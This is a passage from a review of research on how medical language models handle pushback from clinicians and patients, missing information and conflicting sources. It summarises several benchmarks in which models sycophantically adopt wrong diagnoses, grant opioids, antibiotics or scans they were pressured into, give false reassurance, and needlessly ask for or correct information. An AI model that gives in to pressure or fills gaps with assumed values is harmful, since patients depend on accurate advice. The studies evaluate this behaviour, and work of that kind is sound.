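| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Lopez and colleagues describe the models that adopted the clinician's diagnosis most often as conformist and those that did so least often as dogmatic. GPT-4o almost always ended up with the clinician's diagnosis, so its final answer was right about as often as the clinician was. Qwen3-80B Thinking nearly always kept its own diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong.

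Which version of GPT-5 is better depends on how often the clinician is right when the two disagree. Assuming that either the clinician or GPT-5 is right in every disagreement, but never both, a clinician who is right half the time would leave GPT-5 with the right final diagnosis in about 70% of cases without reasoning and 60% with it. If the clinician is right only a fifth of the time, GPT-5 is right in about 61% of cases without reasoning and 80% with it. The two versions do equally well when the clinician is right in roughly 40% of disagreements. A hospital could therefore reasonably prefer the version without reasoning, which gives way more often, for its specialists and the version with reasoning for its students.

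This calculation is rough because the cases a model gets wrong are probably harder than the ones it gets right. The simulated clinicians also wrote short, polished arguments. A tired doctor typing half a sentence might correct a model less often, or mislead it more often.

Of the 21 configurations, all except Llama-3.3-70B followed a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than a poor one. Supporting reasons had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only stated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without. The Claude result resembles Linzmayer and Elhadad's finding that bare assertions swayed GPT-5.4.

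### Does it matter who objects, and when?

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, varied the speaker and the timing of false claims separately. They ran 1.2 million trials on five models with downloadable weights, using 500 factual health questions, each paired with a false claim that a physician had checked. In some trials the user made the claim in the first message. In others the model answered first, and the user objected only if the answer was right.

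The models gave in to a wrong claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the question and 7.0% of the time when it came as an objection to an answer they had just gotten right. The odds of giving in to an objection were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. The ratio was 2.19 for a medical student and only 1.23 for a nurse, so the models did not simply defer in proportion to expertise.

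Invented references made a claim more persuasive when it appeared in the first message, but less persuasive when it was raised as an objection to the model's answer. Ping and colleagues found that the models' visible reasoning included closer scrutiny of fake sources after an initial answer, which may explain the reversal. They also found that results depended more on the question than on the model, so a test with many questions on which models readily give in will make every model look weak.

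*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, the October 2025 study that introduced the MedQA-Followup benchmark, found that timing had a much larger effect in some models. It compared misleading sentences in the original MedQA question with messages sent after the model had answered. Some of these messages were neutral and asked the model to reconsider without suggesting an answer, to check whether a second turn alone made its answers worse.

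| What the model received | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 91.2% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| A wrong suggestion within the question | 89.3% | 92.1% | 78.8% |
| A neutral request to reconsider | 84.6% | 92.0% | 84.4% |
| A wrong suggestion after the answer | 48.6% | 89.5% | 69.1% |
| A passage supporting a wrong option, presented as a search result | 13.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |

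The second, third and fourth rows average results over several wordings. The suggestions always reported someone else's belief, such as a senior clinician's or several colleagues', and usually asked the model to check it independently. GPT-4.1 mostly did so successfully, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. One neutral request to remove any assumptions and answer again lowered Claude's accuracy to 69.6%, so some of its apparent deference was a general tendency to change its answer when questioned.

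GPT-4.1 wrote the passages in the last row, under instructions to support the second most likely option while staying medically accurate and not contradicting the right answer. A model that treats such a passage as a hint about the answer key will choose the wrong option without accepting any false claim. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* also tried several misleading messages in a row, and in 85% of the combinations they did less damage together than their separate effects would have predicted. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

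### Patients who ask for the wrong treatment

Patients usually have less medical authority than doctors when they object, but they may have more reason to persist. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,425 emergency consultations in which the patient wanted something that guidelines advise against: opioids for simple back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a migraine-type headache with no warning signs.

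Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient. Its instructions were never to accept a refusal and to return to the request after each reply, using one of five tactics:

- fear, such as worry about a brain tumour
- stories about friends or previous doctors who agreed
- persistent demands and challenges to the doctor's judgement
- opening with the assumption that the treatment was already decided
- references to supposed medical studies

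In October 2025, nineteen models each played the doctor in 75 conversations of ten exchanges, with the relevant guideline and instructions to be empathetic. Three of them, GPT-4o mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged by majority vote whether the doctor had agreed to the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also played the patient, but removing it from the panel changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts. Two physicians independently graded 95 of the conversations and agreed closely with the panel (kappas of 0.957 and 0.936). The panel was less reliable on evasive answers, finding none in that sample, while the physicians labelled 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as evasive.

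Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never agreed to the request, although with 75 conversations their true rate of agreement could still be nearly 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini agreed in 46.7% of conversations, GPT-5 in 17.3%, and Mistral Medium 3.1 in all of them. Newer and larger models were not consistently more resistant.

Across all 19 models, patients obtained the CT scan in 44.0% of conversations, antibiotics in 37.9% and opioids in 27.2%. GPT-5 had a low overall rate and never prescribed the opioids or antibiotics, but it ordered the scan in 52% of the conversations requesting it. Peng and colleagues suggest that the dangers of opioids are more prominent in training text than the slower harms of unnecessary scans. Each request was tested in only one scenario, so other differences between the three patients could explain the ranking equally well.

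The five tactics had similar success rates, from 35.1% to 39.3%. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, so one tactic may still be somewhat better than another. Doctors also give in to patients who want antibiotics or scans, but no doctors took the test, so the results cannot show whether the models give in more often than doctors do.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, used scripted conversations to measure how resistance changes with each message. They wrote 600 cases in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, for example that a worrying symptom needs no attention, and defends it over five messages. Averaged over 20 model configurations and four kinds of instructions, the rate of unsafe agreement was 5.9% after the first message. It rose to 58.5% when the patient appealed to personal experience and 75.7% when the patient finally demanded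 agreement. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate, at 21.9% over all five messages, but it agreed at least once in half of its conversations.

The tactics always came in the same order, so the final figure may be due to the demand itself or to the four messages before it. Joy and Farhan also counted an answer as unsafe if it gave proper warnings but still supported the patient's belief. This rule is sensible for safety, but it makes the rates hard to compare with those in SycoEval-EM, where the doctor had to agree to a specific treatment to count as giving way.

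### Patients who have already chosen a diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned MedQA questions into conversations with a simulated patient (*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Journal of Medical Internet Research). In the standard version, the patient gave a balanced account of the case. In the biased version, the patient was committed to a plausible wrong answer and stressed whatever seemed to support it, but still included the facts against it. After three rounds, the model chose from the four original options.

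| Model | Standard patient | Committed patient | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |

All six models are old by the standards of late 2026. Their accuracy with the standard patient was within six points of their accuracy on the written questions, so conversation alone doesn't explain the problem. The patient's preferred diagnosis accounted for 46.7% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors and 81.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the one-third expected if errors were random, but they had deliberately picked the most tempting wrong option for the patient to believe. Some models would have chosen that option in more than a third of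 their errors anyway, so its share of errors with the standard patient would be a fairer baseline. For most of the models, a separate reasoning model that read the finished conversation recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The committed patient both stated a belief and told the story differently. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the belief by keeping the clinical facts fixed. They used 1,391 cases to test nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two popular chatbots in October 2026. A simulated patient pressed the same belief for three turns. The belief could be a close alternative to the right diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease that does not exist.

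On average, the models adopted a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. An invented disease replaced the leading diagnosis in 50.0% of conversations with Gemma-3-27B, 2.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna and none with Claude Sonnet 5. Newer models can therefore still accept a wrong diagnosis that is close to the correct one, even if they rarely accept an invented disease.

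The rate at which models adopt a patient's suggested diagnosis leaves out many of the changes they make. When the patient proposed a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one that neither side had put first. When the patient instead expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time. They seem to have treated the doubt as evidence against their diagnosis and looked for another.

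Some of those changes may have been improvements, because well over half of the cases came from DiagnosisArena, where even strong models often miss the diagnosis. Accuracy on the easier MedQA cases is more informative. It fell by 11.3 to 31.9 points after three turns of pressure towards a close alternative, with a drop of about 12 points for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these losses might be smaller in a product that keeps reasoning on.

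### Difficult moments in ordinary consultations

For *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) searched existing records of real and role-played consultations in English and Chinese for four patient behaviours that a doctor should address. Their collection, CPB-Bench, contains 692 dialogues.

| Behaviour | Example | The model fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | a parent says that a baby has started millet porridge and has had no new foods | uses the information without resolving the conflict |
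| False medical claim | vaccines cause autism | accepts the claim without correcting it |
| Self-diagnosis | a web search suggests meningitis | settles on that diagnosis without checking it |
| Resistance to care | a smoker refuses to consider quitting | gives up without exploring the refusal |

Each model wrote the doctor's next reply, and GPT-4o graded it. Failures ranged from 3 for GPT-5 to 95 for Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.4% to 14% of the dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 14 dialogues. A human check found that GPT-4o's labels were right only about 78% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable. Models had particular trouble with contradictions, usually accepting one of the two statements without asking which was true. When a simulated patient continued 189 of the failed conversations, the models corrected few of their mistakes.

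These rates are far lower than those in SycoEval-EM or MedPRESS, largely because the patients behaved naturally and the models had to handle only one difficult remark. They may be closer to everyday use, but rare failures can still be dangerous. In a harder test, Li and colleagues edited 50 dialogues so that the patient reported an alarming or impossible measurement and described it as under control. The original example was a blood sugar of 800 mg/dL, several times the normal level. Llama-3.3-70B missed the problem in 35 of the 50 dialogues, usually giving false reassurance. GPT-4 missed it in 31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2.

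### When should a model change its answer?

An objection is evidence that the model is wrong, and Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. Suppose a model puts the probability of a clot in the woman's lung at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and her doctor disagrees. If doctors object to 40% of the model's wrong diagnoses and 10% of its right ones, an objection is four times as likely when the model is wrong. The objection therefore lowers the odds to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. The model should then take the doctor's alternative seriously and suggest a test that distinguishes between the two diagnoses.

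If the doctor repeats the objection more forcefully, the probability should stay at about 50%, because repetition adds no information. A new fact, such as a scan that showed clear arteries, should lower it much further. Most of the patients in these studies insisted without adding any facts, so there is no good reason for a model to refuse four requests and then grant the fifth.

A competent patient may refuse a scan, but the refusal does not change the probability of disease. The model should respect the decision and explain the risk. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* gives its highest mark only to a model that neither gives in nor becomes unhelpfully rigid, and that explains the clinical basis for its disagreement. A model that holds its position without explaining why the user is wrong receives three out of five.

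Many tests cannot distinguish good judgement from stubbornness, because they only push towards a wrong answer. Every request in SycoEval-EM is inappropriate, so a model that refused all scans would get a perfect score. *MedPRESS* has the same limitation. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tests only cases that the model first diagnosed correctly and counts any later change of diagnosis as a failure. SycoEval-EM could easily add a second headache patient who also asks for a scan but mentions that the pain was sudden and the worst ever, so that the correct response is to order the scan.

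The experiment with arguing clinicians measures changes of answer in both directions, as does *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). In that design, a model receives a rebuttal that argues for a wrong answer if it was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. Both rebuttals rely on fabricated support, so a model that moves to the right answer may have been persuaded by a bad argument. Ideally, the model would reject the invented evidence, re-examine the question, and correct its answer for a sound reason. A score based only on the final answer would not distinguish between these two cases.

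CPB-Bench also measures the opposite error, counting unnecessary corrections in 352 dialogues where the patient had said nothing problematic. When Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-chat explicit instructions for handling the four difficult behaviours, its failures on the difficult dialogues fell from 10 to 2, but its unnecessary corrections rose from 0 to 58. With the same instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's failures fell from 95 to 29 and its unnecessary corrections rose from 4 to 141. GPT-5 had little room to improve. Its failures fell from 3 to 1 and its unnecessary corrections rose from 1 to 6.

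## What does the model do when information is missing?

Suppose the notes for the woman with a clot in her lung left out her knee operation. A model would then have less evidence of a clot, even though nothing in the notes is false or misleading, and its answer may get worse for that reason alone. Whether the model detects the gap and whether it requests the missing fact are separate questions.

### How much accuracy falls

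The simplest test is to remove one kind of information at a time and count the extra mistakes. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, did this with questions from MedQA and Medbullets, a harder set in the style of licensing examinations. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each question without one of six categories: demographic details, current symptoms, past history, physical examination findings, test results, and other details such as who came with the patient. They tested GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models, two Gemini 1.5 models and three small models with downloadable weights, all of them now old.

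On MedQA, removing the examination findings or test results lowered accuracy the most, and removing demographic or miscellaneous details lowered it the least. On Medbullets, the current symptoms mattered most, followed by demographics. The commercial models were more accurate than the small ones but lost more accuracy without key details. A few models improved slightly on some questions when details were removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, did better on Medbullets treatment questions without the miscellaneous details, which may only have distracted it.

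Lim and colleagues also told the models that other physicians had ruled out the right answer. Definite statements caused more errors than tentative ones, and statements attributed to experienced physicians had more influence than those attributed to inexperienced ones. GPT-4o was influenced most. The small Llama models changed little and sometimes became more accurate, apparently through confusion rather than better judgement. The added sentence named the right answer, which may have drawn a weak model's attention to it.

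*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less accurate Llama-3.3-70B became when information was removed from 469 cases drawn from three sets. The model had to give a diagnosis without a list of options. Removing laboratory results lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, imaging by 16.6, symptoms by 7.2 and the physical examination by 7.1. Not every case contained all six categories of information, and social history was often absent, so a small drop may partly reflect how rarely a category appeared. Removing all six at once lowered accuracy by about 29 points, from roughly 45% to 16%. All that remained of one case was that a 50-year-old man had had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour.

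Both studies marked answers against the original key, but even a good doctor might miss the original diagnosis once the deciding test result is removed. The drops in score therefore show how much the diagnosis depended on each kind of information. They are a weaker measure of how well the models handled missing information, because a model that guessed confidently would score the same as one that expressed doubt.

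Tests that remove information from a case may also make incomplete cases look easier than they are. Vignette writers usually know the diagnosis and choose details accordingly, so the details left after a deletion are still helpful ones. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared the case text that benchmarks use with the structured information on record when the patient arrived. Four models diagnosed far better from the benchmark text, and disease names left in the text did not explain the gap.

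Sometimes the hospital has the information but the model never sees it. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that discussions of clinical AI focus too much on invented facts and too little on this failure to find real ones. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) tested how well models find information in real pregnancy records. Models did well when given the relevant evidence directly, but less well when they had to find it in the record of a visit or in the patient's whole history. Longer and more complicated records made the problem worse. Programs that actively searched the record did best. However, the tests used multiple-choice questions and Chinese-language notes from a single hospital in China.

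Early in a consultation, much of the information does not exist yet. *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study in which Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 vignettes. According to Mass General Brigham, where the researchers work, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. But TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that the models failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a list can go wrong in more ways than a single answer.

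The models that Zuo and colleagues tested did about as well in conversation with an unbiased patient as on written questions, so receiving facts in instalments isn't necessarily what makes cases difficult. But *VeriDx* (2026) found that performance fell markedly in stepwise cases, even though each step contained enough information for a sound judgement. The results may differ because Zuo's models only had to pick one of four options at the end, whereas those in *VeriDx* had to list diagnoses, request examinations and revise their plans along the way.

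### Does the model notice the gap?

A missing fact matters only if it could change the decision. CURB-65, a score for how dangerous a case of pneumonia is, illustrates this. The patient gets one point for each of five findings: new confusion, a blood urea above 7 mmol/L, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A score of 0 or 1 usually means low risk, 2 means intermediate risk, and 3 or more means high risk.

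Suppose the urea result has not come back. A confused 70-year-old who is breathing 32 times a minute already has three points. The urea result can only raise the total to four, so the patient is at high risk either way and treatment need not wait for it. An alert 70-year-old with normal breathing and blood pressure has one point, so the urea result determines whether the risk is low or intermediate.

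| Points without urea | Possible total | Risk class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | low either way |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | low or intermediate |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | intermediate or high |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | high either way |

Whether a missing value matters depends on the decision being made as well as the score. If a patient has one point and the urea result is missing, the risk class is uncertain, but high risk can be ruled out because the total cannot reach three.

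Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, turned this idea into a test with 16 clinical scores, including CURB-65. For each case, they worked out the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allowed. The case had a definite answer if the lowest total reached the threshold or the highest fell short of it. Otherwise, the right response was "unable to determine". They tested eight models, all from December 2025 or earlier. For each model, they used only the scores whose rules it could first explain correctly, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance of the score.

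The table combines the eight models' results, calculated from their individual scores.

| Instructions | Nothing missing | Gap cannot change the decision | Gap could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer only | 98% | 89% | 44% |
| Work step by step | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| Work step by step, and choose "unable to determine" if unsure | 99% | 86% | 64% |

The models rarely made mistakes when they had complete information, but they often gave a firm answer when a missing item could have changed it. GPT-5.2 recognised only 11% of these cases when it gave just an answer and 57% when it worked step by step. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 77% with the warning. Asking each model to check its answers did not solve the problem.

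Under the step-by-step instructions, 102 of the 125 errors came from assuming plausible values for the missing items. In one case, a 46-year-old man had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Three points on the eight-item severity score indicate a severe case, and he had four normal items and four missing ones. Gemini 3 Pro noted that a severe score would require at least three of the missing items to be abnormal, and it classified the case as not severe. The opposite error, withholding a result when the available information was sufficient, was less common. GPT-5.2 did not score a newborn because the case description omitted muscle tone, even though the other items already gave the seven points needed for a normal result.

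Gemini's reasoning has some basis, since three abnormal results out of four may well be unlikely and doctors often act on probabilities. Watanabe and colleagues count a case as undecided even if only a very unlikely value would change the answer. That rule is sensible for a simple blood test that the hospital can run within the hour, but applying it to everything would stop most medical decisions. Clinical notes also leave out many normal findings, so it is often right to assume that a patient has no diabetes when the notes don't mention it. Watanabe and colleagues put human performance at 100% in theory, but no clinicians took the test, and a busy doctor might make the same assumptions as the models.

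In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of gap. They kept the patient's details and replaced the right answer with "None of the above". On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose that option about half the time and GPT-4o about 30%. GPT-5.2 chose the option only 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" instead, and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Part of this drop is reasonable, because "I don't know" doesn't accurately describe a model that has ruled out every listed disease. But whenever GPT-5.2 didn't choose the replacement option, it picked a wrong disease.

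### How predictors built on structured records fill gaps

Many decision-support systems do not use an LLM. Programs that predict sepsis or death from structured records take a fixed list of measurements, and many cannot run if one is missing. The usual solution is imputation, which fills the gap with an estimate, such as the average value, the patient's last result or a prediction from the other measurements. A single estimate hides the uncertainty because the program treats it like a real measurement. Multiple imputation fills the gap several times with different plausible values and combines the predictions. If all the values lead to the same decision, the missing measurement probably doesn't matter. This is the same reasoning as in the CURB-65 example, but it uses likely values instead of all possible ones.

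A program can also use a missingness indicator, an extra input that records whether a test result exists. This often improves predictions, because doctors order tests for a reason. Suppose doctors at one hospital measure lactate, a substance that rises in the blood during severe infection, only in patients who look very ill. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the test and 40 of them (20%) die, while 8 of the other 800 (1%) die. A program trained on these records will learn to predict a lower risk of death when the lactate result is missing.

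A second hospital with similar patients then installs the program, but its laboratory cannot measure lactate at night. Every night-time patient has a blank, whether or not they look ill, so their average risk is 4.8%, the same as for the whole group at the first hospital. The program, however, treats the blank as a sign of a 1% risk. The same error can appear within one hospital when it changes its rules for ordering tests. Leaving out the indicator does not fully solve the problem, because if the program fills blanks with the average lactate of the tested patients, who were sicker, it will make healthy patients look ill.

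LLMs face a similar difficulty with written notes, because the meaning of a symptom's absence from the notes depends on what staff usually record. A symptom the notes don't mention suggests that nobody asked about it if staff record every negative finding, but that the patient does not have it if they record only positive findings.

### Does the model ask for the right thing?

A model that detects missing information can ask a question or request a test. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex cases of blood cancer. The models received an initial description and could then request information one item at a time, over three rounds from the first presentation to long-term treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B lowest, at 40.2%. All 32 models scored lowest on weighing the possible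 diagnoses against each other, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself.

More recent models tended to score higher, but the scores do not show whether they requested more useful information, made better use of it, or both. Requesting everything would be a poor strategy in a hospital, where tests cost money, take time and sometimes cause harm.

Wong and colleagues built MedClarify to choose questions more carefully. The system lists possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each, then writes questions that might refute the leading diagnosis, support a less likely one or explore something new. It estimates how much the answer to each question would reduce the uncertainty and asks the one with the largest estimated reduction. It then updates the scores with Bayes' rule and repeats.

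The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for diagnoses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits. A question that rules out two of them whichever way the patient answers leaves 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. A question that only confirms or excludes one of the four leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and 1.58 bits otherwise. On average, 1.19 bits remain, a gain of 0.81, so the first question is better. MedClarify also treats related diseases as partly the same, so that it doesn't ask questions to distinguish two types of pneumonia before it has considered a clot.

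Wong and colleagues tested the system on the 469 cases with all six categories removed. A simulated patient with access to the full record answered the questions. The table combines results from their three sets of cases, all run with Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the model could use | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The bare case, no questions | about 16% |
| The bare case and questions of its own choosing | about 38% |
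| The bare case and MedClarify's questions | about 43% |
| The complete case, no questions | about 45% |

When almost all the information was missing, most of the improvement came from asking questions at all, and choosing them carefully added 5.7 points. Careful choice mattered more when only one category of information was missing. On 170 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine without their imaging results, ordinary questions raised accuracy by about 1 point, while MedClarify's questions raised it by 23.7 points.

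The benefit also depended on the model. With GPT-5.1 on one set of 129 cases, MedClarify raised accuracy from 48.1% to 50.4%, a difference of three cases. The simulated patients gave clear yes-or-no answers, which real patients often do not. The entropy measure does not account for how dangerous each possible diagnosis is. A question that might reveal a clot in the lung can be worth asking even if another question would narrow the list of diagnoses faster.

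### Decide, ask or defer

A model can also hand an uncertain case to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models decide, ask for more evidence, or defer to a clinician. They made 200 versions of 50 synthetic cases by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each. They did not tell the models how much was missing. A model that asked could pick one hidden item, and then had to decide or defer.

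| First choice | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 18.5% | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| Ask | 65.0% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Defer | 16.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% |

At least two models disagreed on 137 of the 200 versions. Qwen responded with a request for more evidence in half of the cases that already included all of it, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. The models ran with different settings, and GPT's reasoning was switched off, which may explain some of the disagreement.

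Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen asked good questions by comparing each item it requested with one drawn at random from the same patient's hidden evidence. Qwen made a diagnosis after seeing 67.6% of the items it requested and 57.1% of the random items. Those diagnoses were correct 64.8% and 66.7% of the time, respectively. Its questions may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, but there is no sign that they made its diagnoses more reliable. The comparison is demanding because the random items came from the patient's own record, so many of them were probably useful too.

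### The cost of holding back

A model that abstains whenever information is missing will make few mistakes but give little help. Waiting can also do harm, for example if a patient with a clot goes untreated while the model requests an old surgical record. If a wrong decision does ten times as much harm as a delay, the model should decide only when its chance of error is below 10%. The right threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with a delay, so it differs between a sore throat and a suspected heart attack.

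In ClinDet-Bench, adding the warning to the step-by-step instructions raised accuracy by 9 points on undecidable cases, where the missing information mattered, and lowered it by 4 points on decidable cases, where it did not. The test contains about equal numbers of each, but if nine out of ten gaps in practice were harmless, the warning would cause nearly four extra errors on decidable cases for every premature answer it prevented. Some models improved without this trade-off. With the warning, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 67% of the undecidable cases, up from 50%, and still answered every decidable one correctly, while GPT-4o improved on both kinds. These results conflict with Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless abstention, but each model faced only about 30 cases of each kind, so the gains are uncertain.

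Yang and Wu measured the same trade-off by also running Qwen with only two choices, to decide or to abstain. It then made 105 right decisions and 32 wrong ones in the 200 versions. With three choices, it avoided 14 of those wrong decisions but lost 43 of the right ones. It also made new right and wrong decisions, so the totals were 78 right and 30 wrong. Adding the third choice therefore reduced errors by two but left 29 more cases undecided, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 15 times as harmful as an undecided case.

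The small reduction in errors came from cases where Qwen already had all the evidence. Its wrong decisions in those cases fell from 9 to 2, largely because it kept asking for information that did not exist. In the 150 versions where something was missing, wrong decisions rose from 23 to 28. That rise is small enough to be chance, but one extra fact may sometimes have led Qwen to answer when it still had too little information to answer correctly.

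## What does the model do when its sources disagree?

Medical advice keeps changing after a model's training ends. Many decision-support systems therefore use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of guidelines, journal articles or web pages and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval supplies newer information and can expose false statements, but the retrieved documents may contradict each other or what the model learned in training.

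When a retrieved document conflicts with a model's training, either one may be out of date, as can happen with the treatment of ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome), a long-term illness in which exertion can make symptoms worse. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes how NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, reversed its advice. Its 2007 guideline supported graded exercise therapy, a programme of fixed increases in activity, but its 2021 guideline told doctors not to offer it. A model trained mostly on older text may still favour graded exercise, and it should then follow the 2021 guideline instead. But if the search returns the 2007 guideline, a model that has learned of the reversal should rely on its training.

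Current documents on ME/CFS also disagree. NICE's 2021 guideline rejects cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment, while a 2023 report from the German institute IQWiG found that it had a short-term benefit. According to Chen, the two bodies appraised the same trial differently.

### The same two documents in a different order

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tests models on documents that contradict each other. Its questions come from a set of 130 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, used in a research competition on online misinformation. Experts had already given each question a yes-or-no answer backed by scientific evidence, and assessors had judged which web pages supported or opposed the treatment. The researchers paired pages that took opposite sides, using each page only once, which left 920 pairs on 81 questions. The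 pages average 2,347 words, and many are informal consumer articles.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) used these pairs to test six small models with downloadable weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Meditron3-8B, Phi-4, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model answered every question under five conditions. The table also includes GPT-4o's results from the original study.

| Documents in the input | Six models, average accuracy | GPT-4o |
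|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 97.5% |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 81.1% |

The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher than the six models' average when the incorrect document came first. These smaller models often failed to pick out a true claim among false ones, which the strongest models in MedMisBench could usually do.

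Reversing the order of the two conflicting documents changed 18.6% of answers on average, ranging from 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B to 25.2% for Phi-4. Random word choice cannot explain this, because Han and colleagues read the answers from the models' probabilities for "yes" and "no". As a control, swapping two documents that agree would show how much of the effect depends on the conflict.

On a yes-or-no question, every flip makes a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, so the accuracy figures show the direction of the flips. On average, about 15% of answers were right only when the correct document came first, and about 4% only when it came second. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were about 7% and 5%. Most of its flips cancelled out, so its accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the two orders.

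Not every model does better when the correct document comes first. In the original study, Meditron3-8B did equally well with either order, and a very small medical model did 5.9 points better when the correct document came second. But Meditron3-8B lost 7.2 points in the later study, perhaps because Han and colleagues wrapped the prompts in a chat format.

The models were often confident even when their answer depended on the order of the documents. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B was almost 100% sure of "yes" with the documents in one order and almost 100% sure of "no" with them in the other. According to one document, exercise raises HDL, the protective form of cholesterol, and lowers triglycerides, a different blood fat. According to the other, exercise does not lower cholesterol directly. A careful reply could accept both statements, but the test allows only "yes"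 or "no".

### Choosing which questions to answer

A system that cannot settle a conflict could abstain. The simplest rule is to answer only when the model is confident, but when the models had only an incorrect document, this rule made their accuracy slightly worse. Han and colleagues therefore combined confidence with a second signal:

score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × risk

Confidence is the larger of the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Risk is a small statistical program's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong even though the model is more than 70% confident. Han and colleagues call this program a conflict detector, although it predicts confident mistakes rather than conflict. An answer with 95% confidence and 60% risk scores 0.175, while one with 80% confidence and 10% risk scores 0.35. The system ranks its answers by score, gives the highest-scoring ones and abstains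 on the rest.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the answers were with this score than with confidence alone.

| Target share of questions answered | Incorrect document only | Incorrect document first, correct second |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +7.2 | +3.6 |
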